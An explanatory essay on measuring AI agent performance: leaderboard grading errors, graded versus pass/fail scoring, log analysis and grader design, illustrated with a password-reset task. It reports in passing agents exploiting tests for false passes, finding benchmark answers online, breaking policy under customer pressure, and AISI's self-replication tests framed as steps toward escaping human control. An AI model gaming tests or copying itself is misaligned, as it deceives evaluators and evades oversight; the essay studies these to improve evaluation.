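An evaluator could check the tasks and the grading rule, find both sound, and still publish a wrong score. Liu found several such cases by recalculating results from the published records of two leaderboards.

The most serious case involves the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs many benchmarks with shared software. HAL tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks, using both the Tool-Calling scaffold, which was designed for the benchmark, and the Generalist scaffold, which is meant for any task. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution looks something up or changes the database, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling on average. A reader could easily conclude that general-purpose agents perform much worse because they are built to be flexible.

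The actual reason was how the conversations ended. τ-bench grades a run only when the agent calls a function that ends the conversation or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist often sent a closing message and exited before either happened. τ-bench then recorded a zero, as it would for a failed run. It graded 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of Generalist's.

Liu graded the remaining runs using the benchmark's own rule. Generalist's average rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap. Generalist still trailed in seven of the nine model-by-model comparisons, mostly by a few points, and each of its scores was based on 40 to 82 runs.

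Most of the gain came from tasks that require only lookups, which τ-bench passes whenever the database is unchanged, so even an idle agent passes them. The correction therefore treats the two scaffolds alike, but 43% is a poor estimate of how many customers Generalist helped. On tasks that require a change to the database, Generalist's score rose less, from 28% to 33%. Those successes are more convincing because all 23 newly passed runs contained the required change.

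HAL's records had other errors. The grader replays the reference actions to work out the correct final state, and the software saved these in the same list as the agent's actions. Liu found reference actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools, yet the record showed the complete correct sequence, which could mislead anyone reading it to check a score. HAL also counted some model calls twice when calculating costs, so it listed one run at $149.98 instead of $74.99.

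The other leaderboard, for τ²-bench, offers a command that regrades saved runs with newer software. For four files of telecom runs, the command failed to recognise the type of agent and rebuilt the simulation without the customer's tools. The replayed calls to those tools all failed, but the command still reported a success rate for each file, 59 to 82 points lower than before.

HAL's maintainers reproduced all three of the errors in their data and added warnings to the leaderboard within about five weeks of Liu's report, but they left the archived numbers unchanged. Liu expects similar errors elsewhere because other benchmarks connect their software in similar ways, but two leaderboards are too few to establish how common such errors are.

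### What a correct pass leaves out

Even a correct verdict records only whether the agent passed or failed. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) argues that, as a result, many benchmarks stop distinguishing the best agents too early. The paper describes two separate problems.

One problem with end-to-end scores is that the differences between leading agents are too small to measure. In September 2026, only 3.6 percentage points separated the first and tenth agents on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. Neighbours in the ranking were typically one or two tasks apart, or 0.2 to 0.4 points. A statistical test that could usually detect a gap of about 6.3 points found no significant difference between any two of the ten.

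Stronger tests change the ranking of agents without making it more trustworthy. When Dong, Zhan and Hu applied the stronger tests from *SWE-ABS*, 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs with unequal scores swapped places. Removing a similar share of each agent's passes at random swapped about as many. The stronger tests were more useful for identifying a leading group, which shrank from 23 agents to five. The remedies they propose for close scores include using more tasks, running more attempts and reporting groups of tied agents instead of exact ranks.

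The other problem is that an agent gets no credit for doing better than the passing standard. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests in which better solutions earn higher scores. Those scores separate the top ten models into three groups that differ significantly. Dong, Zhan and Hu regraded the same runs, counting a run as a pass if it matched the median human contestant. Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, and all ten were statistically tied.

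Raising the standard to the contest winner's score didn't solve this. It split the newer top ten into two groups, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every contest. Evaluators can use a single standard to distinguish agents whose ability is near it, but they learn little about the rest.

### Graded credit without rewarding failure

Dong, Zhan and Hu propose scoring how good a successful result is. Suppose the task is to speed up a database query. Let J be the running time of the agent's version, J_base the original time and J_ref the time of a strong reference solution. A run that fails the required checks, for example because the query returns the wrong data, scores zero. Otherwise the score is

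min(3, max(0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)))

If the original query takes 80 seconds and the reference takes 20, an agent that cuts it to 40 seconds scores 0.5. Matching the reference scores 1, and reaching 5 seconds scores 2. The logarithm gives equal credit each time the speed doubles, and the limit of 3 prevents one task from dominating the average.

One study measured quantities such as speed-up on 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work in a command-line window. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied when runs were scored only as pass or fail. On a portfolio-optimisation task, every run by these three models passed, but the median speed-up was 10.9 times for Claude Opus 5 and 1.3 times for the other two. Each model had only three attempts per task, so the results are better evidence of differences on individual tasks than of an overall ranking.

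The main argument for all-or-nothing credit is that nearly finished work can be useless, as with the restaurant game in which nobody could serve a customer. Giving such runs partial credit in an average hides the failures that matter most to the user.

This proposal largely avoids that objection because a run that fails the checks still scores zero. But the averages can mislead. An agent that matches the reference on all ten tasks averages 1.0, while one that fails six tasks and reaches the limit on the other four averages 1.2. Most people would prefer the first agent. It is therefore essential to report the share of runs that pass before the average quality, as Dong, Zhan and Hu do.

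Graded credit also makes sense only if a better result is worth more to the user. If a nightly report has to finish before morning, cutting its running time from one minute to five seconds may be worth nothing. Many tasks, such as issuing a refund or changing a setting, have no scale to grade on, and pass or fail is usually the natural measure. Dong, Zhan and Hu found that 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tests compare a quantity with a threshold. They found no such tests in samples of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from OSWorld-Verified and 20 from τ²-bench.

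Graded scoring also adds little when a benchmark already separates the leading agents. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass-or-fail scoring divided the top ten agents into four groups, while graded scoring divided them into three. The case for graded scoring is therefore strongest on benchmarks like ALE-Bench, where many agents meet the standard and better solutions have real value.

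Measuring a quantity can also help evaluators notice false passes. In the Terminal-Bench experiment, two runs by GPT-5.3-Codex passed by exploiting the tests, and both stood out in the measured results. But agents can also gain more by cheating when scores can go higher, so evaluators still need checks that agents can't easily fool.

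## When is it right to score intermediate steps?

Most of the step scores described so far were misleading because people used them in place of the result. But steps can be worth scoring for other reasons, most obviously when a developer wants to know why a run failed.

### Finding where a run broke

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, describe an agent that had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to move into the repository's folder failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It built the whole site in the wrong place. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the version-control tool reported that there was no repository there. A pass-or-fail grader records only that the run failed, and the error message appears at step 23, but a developer needs to fix the mistake at step 2.

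Zhao and colleagues looked for this kind of mistake, which they call the decisive error, in 1,184 failed runs on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench. A model drafted the labels, and two people checked every run. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The decisive error typically came at step 7, but no sign of trouble appeared until about step 16. In 57.9% of the failures, the agent already had the information it needed but ignored or misread it. In 32.8%, it lacked the necessary knowledge or skill, and in 9.4%, something in the environment blocked it or the cause fitted no category. Telling an agent to check its assumptions might prevent many failures of the first kind, but it won't teach it to use an unfamiliar tool.

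The people who checked these labels knew that the runs had failed. When a model read only the beginning of a run, without knowing the outcome, it flagged at most 8.7% of failures before they became unrecoverable. These labels help explain a failure, but they can't replace checking the result.

A developer may also need to know which part of the agent to change. *Position: Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov et al., 2026) points out that a coding agent combines a model with instructions, tools, a working environment and several kinds of feedback. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 scored from 58.0% to 79.8% depending on the scaffold. A developer whose agent scores 58% can't tell from that number which part is limiting the score. They could change one part at a time and rerun the benchmark, but a single task can take hours.

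Gorinova and colleagues, who work at the software vendor Tessl, therefore want benchmarks to test the parts separately as well. They compare this to programming, where unit tests check individual pieces of a program and integration tests check that the pieces work together. They agree that end-to-end scores reflect real use, but they object to using them as the only measure and to treating them as a property of the model rather than of the whole system.

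Both points are hard to dispute, but a component test doesn't show how much a better component would improve the end result. Measuring that takes an experiment like the earlier one, in which a person located screen elements for the web agent SeeAct. This helped, but SeeAct still failed nearly half the tasks.

### Reading logs to check the benchmark

A log contains the agent's instructions, everything it did and the grader's verdict. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators have to read logs to find out whether a score reflects ability, whether that ability will carry over to real use, and whether the agent did anything dangerous.

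Their main example is the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, which they ran with 13 models. They began with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones. Two model judges then compared the failed runs with the airline's policy and the answer key, and people checked each task. They concluded that 25 tasks were flawed. In nine, the expected actions conflicted with the policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 (the chance that all five attempts succeed) from 20.8% to 40.0%.

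Those two averages imply that pass^5 on the 25 excluded tasks was 1.6%. Either broken or very hard tasks would produce such a low figure, and these tasks drew attention partly because of their low success rates. A separate review by Amazon researchers supports most of the exclusions, since 20 of the 24 tasks it flagged are also on Kirgis and colleagues' list. The model judges were less selective. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, about a third of which the human reviewers considered sound.

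*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* collected logs from 21,730 runs and used a language model to search 1,634 of them, from three benchmarks, for particular behaviours. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, the agent had found the benchmark's answers online. In roughly 40% of failed tasks across the three benchmarks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, though the obstacle may not have caused the failure.

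Some of the problems came from conflicting instructions. AssistantBench's instructions required a blank answer if agents couldn't find the information, while the scaffold's required an answer along with a marker that the task was unsolved. Agents therefore sometimes returned their reason for giving up, which the benchmark counted as an answer. In a further check on τ-bench, the team found that one scaffold's worked examples included benchmark tasks, so it had to discard the results of runs it had already paid for.

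These faults don't show up in a percentage, and people can miss them even when they read the logs. The leaderboard's published results still included the ungraded airline runs that Liu later discovered.

Log analysis usually depends on model judges, which make mistakes, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task. This fits the earlier evidence that judges do better on narrow questions. They still advise evaluators to compare the judge's labels with human ones, using logs that were not used to write the judge's instructions.

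### Steps that the task requires or forbids

Sometimes the person who requests the work also cares how the agent does it. For example, a shop may want its agent to get the customer's confirmation before issuing a refund. A grader that ignores the steps then checks only part of the task.

*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) measured how often an agent reaches the right final state without following the required procedure. The agents worked in GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and track problems. In each task, the agent had to read some files, look through the existing problem reports, create one new report, write a file, leave everything else unchanged and verify the result. It then had to return a short message in a fixed format. The evaluation software disrupted many runs, for instance by rejecting requests for a few seconds or withdrawing the agent's permissions.

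Of 1,879 runs with both measures available, 318 (17%) left GitLab in the correct state but failed the full requirements. All 318 lacked a valid closing message, and 311 had also skipped required reading. In the study's two main conditions, about a quarter of the runs that reached the correct state failed the task as a whole.

It is debatable how serious these failures are. The prompt gave the agents the exact text to write, so reading the files couldn't have improved the result. In a real investigation, though, an agent that wrote its report without reading the evidence would be making up its findings. The errors are also linked. The verification step rejects a run with missing reads, and the closing message is valid only after verification, so a single skipped file could account for all of a run's violations. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1, so the 17% is a poor guide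 to what current models do.

In another of Gupta's experiments, when agents running GPT-4o mini tried to finish too early in certain situations, they received a neutral reminder and could take one more turn. Full successes rose from 44 to 93 out of 144, while correct final states rose from 73 to 96. More than half of the improvement in full successes came from agents completing the procedure in runs where the final state would have been right anyway, so a check of the final state alone would have missed that gain.

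ToolSandbox, mentioned earlier for its intermediate checks, offers a way to score required and forbidden steps without prescribing a whole route. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2025), in *ToolSandbox*, define milestones as events that must happen and minefields as events that must not. In one task, the user wants to send a text message from a phone whose mobile service is off. The milestones are:

- The phone's settings show that mobile service is on.
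- The agent looks up the recipient in the contacts, before or after turning the service on.
- The agent calls the message tool with the right details, after both of those events.
- The message database contains the right text and number.

The agent can make any number of other calls in between, including a failed attempt to send the message. The program finds the best match between the run and the milestones that respects their order, and gives each milestone a score from 0 to 1. If M is the average of those scores, then

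score = M × I

where I is 0 if the agent triggers any minefield and 1 otherwise. One minefield task asks for a calculation that depends on the current time, which the agent has no way to find out. GPT-4 invented a time and called the calculation tool anyway, so it scored zero.

Averaging milestone scores has the same weakness as other partial credit. An agent that turned on the phone service, found the contact and then stopped would score about 0.5 without sending a message. Milestones can also be too strict. If the agent asked the user for the number instead of looking it up, it would lose credit even though the message arrived correctly. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that writing good milestones takes detailed knowledge of the tools and many revisions.

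Minefields can reward agents for doing nothing. The small model Mistral-7B scored 76.8 on the impossible tasks and GPT-4o scored 42.0, although GPT-4o did much better overall (73.0 against 29.8). Mistral-7B often failed to call any tools, so it seldom made a forbidden call. It got credit for inaction rather than restraint, as the idle agent did on τ-bench.

Scoring steps also helps when two failures have very different consequences. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* paper notes that web benchmarks give a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. It also found agents booking flights with the wrong card. On τ-bench, Kirgis and colleagues counted how often a simulated customer talked the agent into breaking the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo broke policy this way about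 four times as often. An airline would probably prefer an agent that fails by refusing a valid request to one that pays refunds it shouldn't.

### When almost every run fails

If a task is too hard for every available agent, the end-to-end scores are all close to zero and give little evidence of which agent is better. An agent with a 2% chance of completing each task in a 39-task benchmark has a 45% chance of completing none of them (0.98³⁹). Even at 5% per task, the chance of scoring zero is 14%.

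*ReplicatorBench* (2026) has 39 tasks, each of which asks an agent to repeat a published study in the social or behavioural sciences using new data. It records whether the agent reached the right overall result and also divides the work into three stages with a total of 3,128 checkpoints, or about 80 per task. Two agents that never complete a task can therefore have quite different scores. But the checkpoints provide much less information than 3,128 separate tasks would, because an agent that fails to find suitable data may lose most of the later checkpoints for that one reason.

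Similarly, only one migration in ScarfBench fully succeeded, so the average share of tests passed was the only practical way to compare how well the agents' software worked. Kirgis and colleagues give an example from SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems that agents rarely solved. Agents that wrote tests for their own code were more likely to get intermediate parts right, but so few runs succeeded that the final scores didn't reflect this.

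Partial scores like these can show progress before any agent finishes a task, but they don't predict when one will, because the remaining steps may be much harder than the ones agents can already do.

### Components of a dangerous task

When safety evaluators hope that no model can complete a task, they often test parts of it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, measures whether models could copy themselves onto other computers without human help. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the success rate on these self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests are simplified, and AISI describes the abilities they measure as prerequisites for escaping human control. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* adds that the institute still considered models unlikely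 to replicate themselves under real-world conditions, so the 60% was not the chance that a model could escape.

Even a model that passed every component test might fail the whole task. Small error rates compound over a long task, as they do with API calls and clicks, and a model that starts each test from a correct state doesn't have to deal with its own earlier mistakes. In the whole task, the model also has to combine the parts. AISI found that models could identify and retrieve the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid (a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering), but struggled to complete a design, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order.

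Failing a component can be stronger evidence than passing one. If every route to a dangerous result requires a certain ability and the model lacks it, the model can't reach that result alone. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) builds an argument of this kind for cyberattacks. It lists ways a model could help an attacker, picks the easiest, and represents each with tasks that evaluators can run safely. A model that fails these tasks probably can't help with harder attacks.

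The argument depends on a complete list of routes and on tasks that resemble the real work. Goemans and colleagues doubt that anyone can list new kinds of attack before they have been seen, so they add monitoring after the model's release. UK AISI says its narrow cyber tasks cover only some of the abilities relevant to real attacks.

A model can also fail a test that it is able to pass. Kirgis and colleagues cite an AISI cyber evaluation that underestimated models because it counted refusals as failures. In another cyber evaluation, installing missing software raised performance by 10%. Evaluators therefore need to read the logs before treating a failure as reassuring. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) demonstrates this kind of check on 40 hacking challenges.

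The best reason to score intermediate steps is that a person can complete the steps a model can't. AISI asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol for recreating a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet. The models made the process more accessible without having to complete all of it.

Missing a danger can also cost far more than overstating it. Let p be the probability that a model can do serious harm, M the cost of wrongly treating it as safe, and A the cost of taking precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. If the precautions would prevent the harm, they are worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)A, or

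p > A / (A + M)

If M is 99 times A, the threshold is 1%. A component score can then justify precautions even if the model would probably fail the whole task. A company deciding whether an agent can handle refunds has no comparable reason to accept an inflated score.

Kirgis and colleagues apply similar reasoning to rare, harmful acts, such as a coding agent deleting a database. They recommend a search that misses as few cases as possible, since people can easily check the small number it flags. False alarms still waste time and money. A safety team that reports a component score as the chance of a catastrophe will also lose credibility when people examine the claim.

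### Does the step score predict the outcome?

A step score used to compare agents needs a name that describes what it measures. The offline phone tests discussed earlier reported a "success rate" for agents that never operated a phone, which can mislead readers even if every number is correct. "Share of recorded actions matched" would be clumsier but accurate.

The score should also appear beside the end-to-end result, not be averaged into it. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov et al., 2026) uses model judges to rate coding agents on their end result, instruction-following, tool use, avoidable mistakes and pleasantness. It combines these ratings with a score from automated checks, weighting all six equally, so an agent could make up for unfinished work by being pleasant. AgentLens also publishes the separate scores, so developers can see when this has happened.

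Those scores can be used to test whether good tool use goes with good results. Across 15 systems, the tool-use rating correlated at 0.68 with the judges' rating of the end result but only at 0.40 with the automated checks. The 0.68 may partly reflect the judges' rating habits, since they produced both ratings from the same runs. With so few systems, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.40 runs from about −0.14 to 0.76, so the relationship could be strong or absent.

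Some steps appear to predict success better. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* logs, agents that took explicit action to verify their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Agents that corrected an error during a run were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. But verifying and correcting work may be easier on easy tasks, which the agents would have completed anyway. Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting for the task and the model, and making causal claims only after an experiment that changes the behaviour.

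Simply counting errors is much less useful. Zhao and colleagues found that in 71% of successful runs, the agent had also recovered from at least one error. How the agent reacted to errors seemed to matter more. It responded to an error signal in 92% of successful runs, but in only 37% of failed runs before they became unrecoverable. The method may explain part of this difference, because a successful run never becomes unrecoverable and so gives the agent more time to respond.

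Even a good predictor can stop working once developers train agents to score well on it. For example, the phone agent rewarded for matching recorded actions got better at matching them but hardly any better at finishing tasks. Gorinova and colleagues suggest using slower evidence, such as how often developers later undo an agent's changes, to decide which quick signals to keep trusting.

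## What does a sound end-to-end measurement require?

Suppose a tennis club runs a small web service for booking courts. Members sign in with an email address and a password, and anyone who forgets the password has to phone the office. The club wants to know whether a coding agent can add a password reset. This is ordinary work for an agent, and there are many ways to get it nearly right.

### Write the outcome as facts someone can check

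"Add password reset" leaves too much to decide after the runs have finished. Before any agent starts, the evaluator should turn the request into statements that will be either true or false of the finished service:

- A member who asks for a reset receives one email with a link.
- The link lets the member choose a new password. Afterwards the new password works and the old one doesn't.
- The link works once and expires after 30 minutes.
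- A request for an address without an account shows the same page and sends no email, so strangers can't find out who is a member.
- All other members can still sign in, and bookings work as before.

These statements don't mention function names or database tables, so the agent can design the feature as it likes. But the request must include anything the agent couldn't reasonably infer, such as the 30-minute limit. Otherwise, an agent could build a working reset with a one-hour limit and fail the check, just as correct patches failed in SWE-bench Verified because of unstated requirements. The grader must also be able to find the feature, so the request should ask for a link to it on the sign-in page.

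### Start every attempt from the same place

The evaluator saves the service's code and a database of, say, 50 invented members. Each attempt gets a fresh copy of both in its own container. If attempts shared a database, a password changed in one attempt could make a sign-in fail in the next. Li and colleagues warn that shared records or leftover side effects make the results of repeated attempts unreliable. The copy should also omit later versions of the code, in case the club's developers have since built the feature.

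Email and time are part of the starting state too. A stand-in mail server can collect messages instead of delivering them, and an adjustable clock lets the grader test the 30-minute limit without waiting.

A fixed starting state can be messy. In *ClawForge*, Lai, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 362 command-line tasks, many of which began with outdated, half-finished or conflicting records. The models completed between 35.9% and 45.3% of the tasks. They almost always avoided duplicating something that already existed, but when they had to replace a wrong record with the right one, the best model succeeded only 17.4% of the time. For the tennis club, the evaluator could include in the starting state an unused table of reset links from a developer's abandoned attempt. Real projects contain leftovers like this, and an agent that doesn't look for them may build a second, conflicting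 version.

### Keep the grader out of the agent's reach

The agent can use the project's existing tests, but the grader's checks belong on a different machine, where the agent can't read or change them. When the agent finishes, the evaluator copies its code into a clean container and starts the service there.

Grading inside the agent's own container is riskier than grading in a clean one, because the agent could replace the program that runs the tests. A cheating agent could have scored 100% on SWE-Lancer this way. Grading in a clean container also reveals honest mistakes. For example, the agent may have installed a library by hand without adding it to the project's dependencies, so the service works only where the agent built it.

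The evaluator should also limit internet access to what the task needs. Otherwise an agent might find a published solution, and the score would partly measure its ability to search.

### Compare the state before and after

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) describes a precise way to check both the requested change and any damage. Its 224 tasks use working copies of four office services (Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar). The evaluation software saves every database table before and after a run and computes the difference, ΔS, which consists of all the records the agent added, deleted or modified.

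The task's designers write assertions about ΔS. Each assertion specifies a type of change, a table, conditions on the record's contents and the number of records that should match. In one Box task, the agent has to delete a misfiled copy of a document and tag the correctly filed one. This takes two assertions, one for each change.

Everything else falls under a general rule, which Pysklo and colleagues call the closed-world invariant. Each change in ΔS must match an assertion or involve only fields on an ignore list, such as the time a record was last updated. If A is the set of assertions, F is the ignore list, and cover(A, F) is the set of changes they account for, then

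clean = 1 if ΔS \ cover(A, F) is empty, and 0 otherwise

pass = clean × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ

where \ means "with these removed" and each aᵢ is 1 if assertion i holds and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that satisfies eight of ten assertions but also deletes an unrelated file scores zero, even on the benchmark's partial-credit measure. As with a goal database, the designers don't have to anticipate every kind of damage.

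For the password reset, the grader can apply this comparison to the finished service by saving the database, resetting one member's password through the website, and saving the database again. That member's stored password must be the only one that changed. If the agent's update command lacks the condition that limits it to one member, a single reset gives everyone the same new password, but the member who asked for it would notice nothing wrong. The comparison catches this serious fault, which a test of the web page could miss.

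However, the closed-world rule needs to be looser here. In Agent-Diff the agent works with finished software, so the designers know every table in advance. An agent that writes software might store reset links in a new table or use signed links that need no storage. The rule should therefore cover the records that existed at the start and allow new tables and columns.

A database comparison also misses anything outside the database. The grader has to check the stand-in mail server for the sent email and run its own copy of the existing tests to see whether sign-in and booking still work.

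### Test the grader before testing agents

An evaluator can find many grading faults before paying for a single agent run, by grading submissions whose correct verdict is already known.

| Submission | Correct verdict | Likely cause of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The original code, unchanged | Fail | The checks don't test for the new feature |
| A developer's reference solution | Pass | A check is wrong, or the task is impossible |
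| A valid solution with a different design, such as signed links | Pass | The checks require one particular design |
| The reference solution with one planted fault | Fail | The checks don't cover that fault |

For the password reset, the planted faults could be a link that works twice, a link that never expires, a page that looks different when the address has no account, and a reset that changes everyone's password. Each fault needs its own submission. If one submission contained all four, the grader would fail it after catching any one of them, and the evaluator wouldn't learn whether the grader can catch the other three.

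In mutation testing, programmers plant faults in code to see whether tests catch them. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this reveals about tests that running them on a reference solution doesn't. They collected 5,086 written requirements from eight software projects, each with the developers' own test. They had agents write tests from the requirements without seeing the code that met each requirement, then ran those tests on the real code and on faulty versions of it.

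The agent with the highest pass rate wrote tests that accepted the correct code for 82.8% of the requirements. But only 33.8% of the requirements had tests that also caught every fault the developers' test caught. An evaluator who ran the agent's tests only on the reference solution would have approved every test that accepted the correct code, although about three fifths of them missed at least one of those faults.

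This standard is strict because missing one fault is enough to fail it, and the developers' tests may check details that the requirement doesn't mention. Of the tests that accepted the correct code but missed a fault, 90% to 99% missed it where the requirement left the setup unclear or didn't state the expected result. Writing the outcome as explicit facts should therefore improve both the grader and the request.

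The evaluator should also grade the same submission several times, since a slow mail server could change the verdict. Qi and colleagues kept a requirement only if the developers' test passed in three separate runs.

### Repeat the attempts

A single attempt at each task shows little about whether an agent is dependable. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a hotel guest who asks to switch a $1,450 booking from a suite to a cheaper room. Company policy allows this only with a manager's approval, but the model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. An evaluator who ran the task once would have had a one in four chance of missing the violation.

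Suppose an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed. The usual measures for that task are

pass@1 = c / n

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts. pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k estimates the chance that all k succeed. A benchmark calculates the measure for each task and then takes the average.

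If an agent adds the password reset correctly in eight of ten attempts, its pass@1 is 80%. Of the 120 possible sets of three attempts, 56 contain only successes, so pass^3 is 47%. Only two attempts failed, so any set of three includes a success and pass@3 is 100%.

pass@k is useful when someone can recognise the successful attempt. The tennis club could ask for three versions, run its checks on each and keep one that passes. It can't do this with refunds, because a failed attempt may already have paid the wrong customer. For work that an agent repeats without supervision, pass^k is the more relevant measure.

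On ThinkingBox's 507 business tasks, Claude Opus 5 has a pass@1 of 66.50% and a pass^20 of 47.53%. If it had the same 66.5% chance on every task, its pass^20 would be 0.665²⁰, or about 0.03%. The actual figure is much higher because the model's success rate varies between tasks. It passed 241 of them on all 20 attempts and averaged about 36% on the rest. A company could use the model with some confidence for the first group if the company can identify those tasks in advance.

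Qwen3.8-27B has a much larger gap between what it can do and what it does reliably. It passed 89.35% of the tasks in at least one of 20 attempts, but only 10.93% in all 20. A reader can't infer either figure from its pass@1 of 51.70%.

A high k also magnifies grading errors. If a grader wrongly rejects 1% of successful runs, a perfect agent would pass all 20 attempts on only about 82% of tasks (0.99²⁰). Reporting pass^20 therefore requires a grader with an extremely low false-fail rate.

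More attempts also can't make up for a small number of tasks. Attempts at the same task tend to have the same result, so Li and colleagues calculated the standard error of pass@1 by resampling whole tasks. For Claude Opus 5, which made 10,140 attempts in all, the standard error was 1.9 percentage points. It would have been about 0.5 points if the attempts were independent. The model's lead of 1.1 points over GPT-5.4 could easily be due to chance.

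### Check a sample by hand

Testing the grader on prepared submissions can't reveal every mistake it makes on real ones, so people need to grade some of the runs too. Suppose the club's evaluator now has 50 tasks and 20 attempts at each. The grader passes 700 of the 1,000 runs. Reviewers who can't see its verdicts examine 100 randomly chosen passes and 100 randomly chosen failures. They find 26 of the passes were really failures and 9 of the failures were successes.

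Scaled up, that is 182 false passes among the 700 and 27 false fails among the 300. The agent therefore succeeded in about 700 − 182 + 27 = 545 runs and failed in 455. The false-pass rate among failures and the false-fail rate among successes are

a = 182 / 455 = 0.40

b = 27 / 545 ≈ 0.05

Solving the earlier equation for the true success rate s gives

s = (q − a) / (1 − a − b) = (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40 − 0.05) ≈ 0.55

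The reported 70% was about 15 points too high.

The scaling is easy to forget, but it is needed because half of the hand-graded runs were passes, compared with 70% of all runs. Without it, the rates from the 200 hand-graded runs would be a = 26/117 ≈ 0.22 and b = 9/83 ≈ 0.11, and the formula would give a "corrected" score of 71%. The audit would then seem to confirm the original 70%, which is badly inflated.

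The scaled counts already give 545 successes for these 1,000 runs, so the evaluator doesn't need the formula here. It is useful for later runs that nobody checks by hand. If the same agent scores 75% on next month's runs, its estimated success rate is (0.75 − 0.40) / 0.55, or about 64%, assuming the grader's error rates haven't changed.

With 100 runs in each group, the corrected score of 55% has a margin of error of about six points. It is also sensitive to the false-pass rate, and would be 44% if the true rate were 0.50 instead of 0.40.

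The correction becomes unstable when a + b is close to 1, because the formula divides by a very small number. With a = 0.60 and b = 0.30, a one-point change in the reported score moves the corrected score by ten points. If q is lower than a, the formula gives a negative success rate. In such cases, the evaluator should repair the grader or have people grade the runs directly.

### Ask whether a person would accept the work

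A password reset could pass every check and still disappoint the club because the email looks like a scam or the new page doesn't match the rest of the site. Project maintainers rejected many patches that had passed their tests, and the same can happen with any work that has to satisfy a person.

The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, directly measures whether an agent's work is accepted. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth a combined $144,000. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, as 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports. When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work for 2.5% of the projects.

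The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports much higher results from July 2026. Reviewers accepted 15.8% of Claude Fable 5's projects, 8.3% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 6.3% of GPT-5.5's. Better models explain only part of the rise, because the newer agents also had a second agent to criticise their drafts, as well as up to 24 hours and a budget of $50 per project ($150 for Fable 5).

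One project shows why reviewers have to open the files. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed.

Human review is slow, so the Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge that opens the files and compares them with the professional's. The Center adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate on four earlier models matched the human reviewers' 3.3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human reviewers accepted 6.25% and 8.33%, respectively.

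The judge's error rates changed from one agent to the next, as the Universal Verifier's had. On the earlier models, the judge passed only about 3% of all projects, so it can't have wrongly passed much more than 3% of the failures. For GPT-5.5, it must have wrongly passed at least 12% of the failures, even if it correctly passed every success. GPT-5.5's failures probably looked more like finished work. An evaluator who corrected GPT-5.5's score with the old false-pass rate would have got at least 15%, more than twice the true figure. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could still be useful for comparisons.

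Human reviewers also make mistakes. The maintainers who reviewed AI patches for METR accepted only about 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had already merged. The tennis club could measure its reviewers' error rate by mixing a few professionally written password resets with the agent's and not telling the reviewers which are which.

### A recent test on everyday tasks

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) applies several of these principles to 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or checking a bill. It bases the tasks on patterns in more than ten million requests to personal assistants. The agent starts with a folder of emails, receipts, chat logs and other files. The folder typically holds 188 files, some of which are outdated or contradict each other. Four people other than its author reviewed each task.

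Ten tasks have program-based tests. For the other 90, a model judge answers true-or-false questions about the result, and a run passes only if it meets every criterion. More than half of the 721 criteria concern safety, such as whether the agent kept private information out of an email reply.

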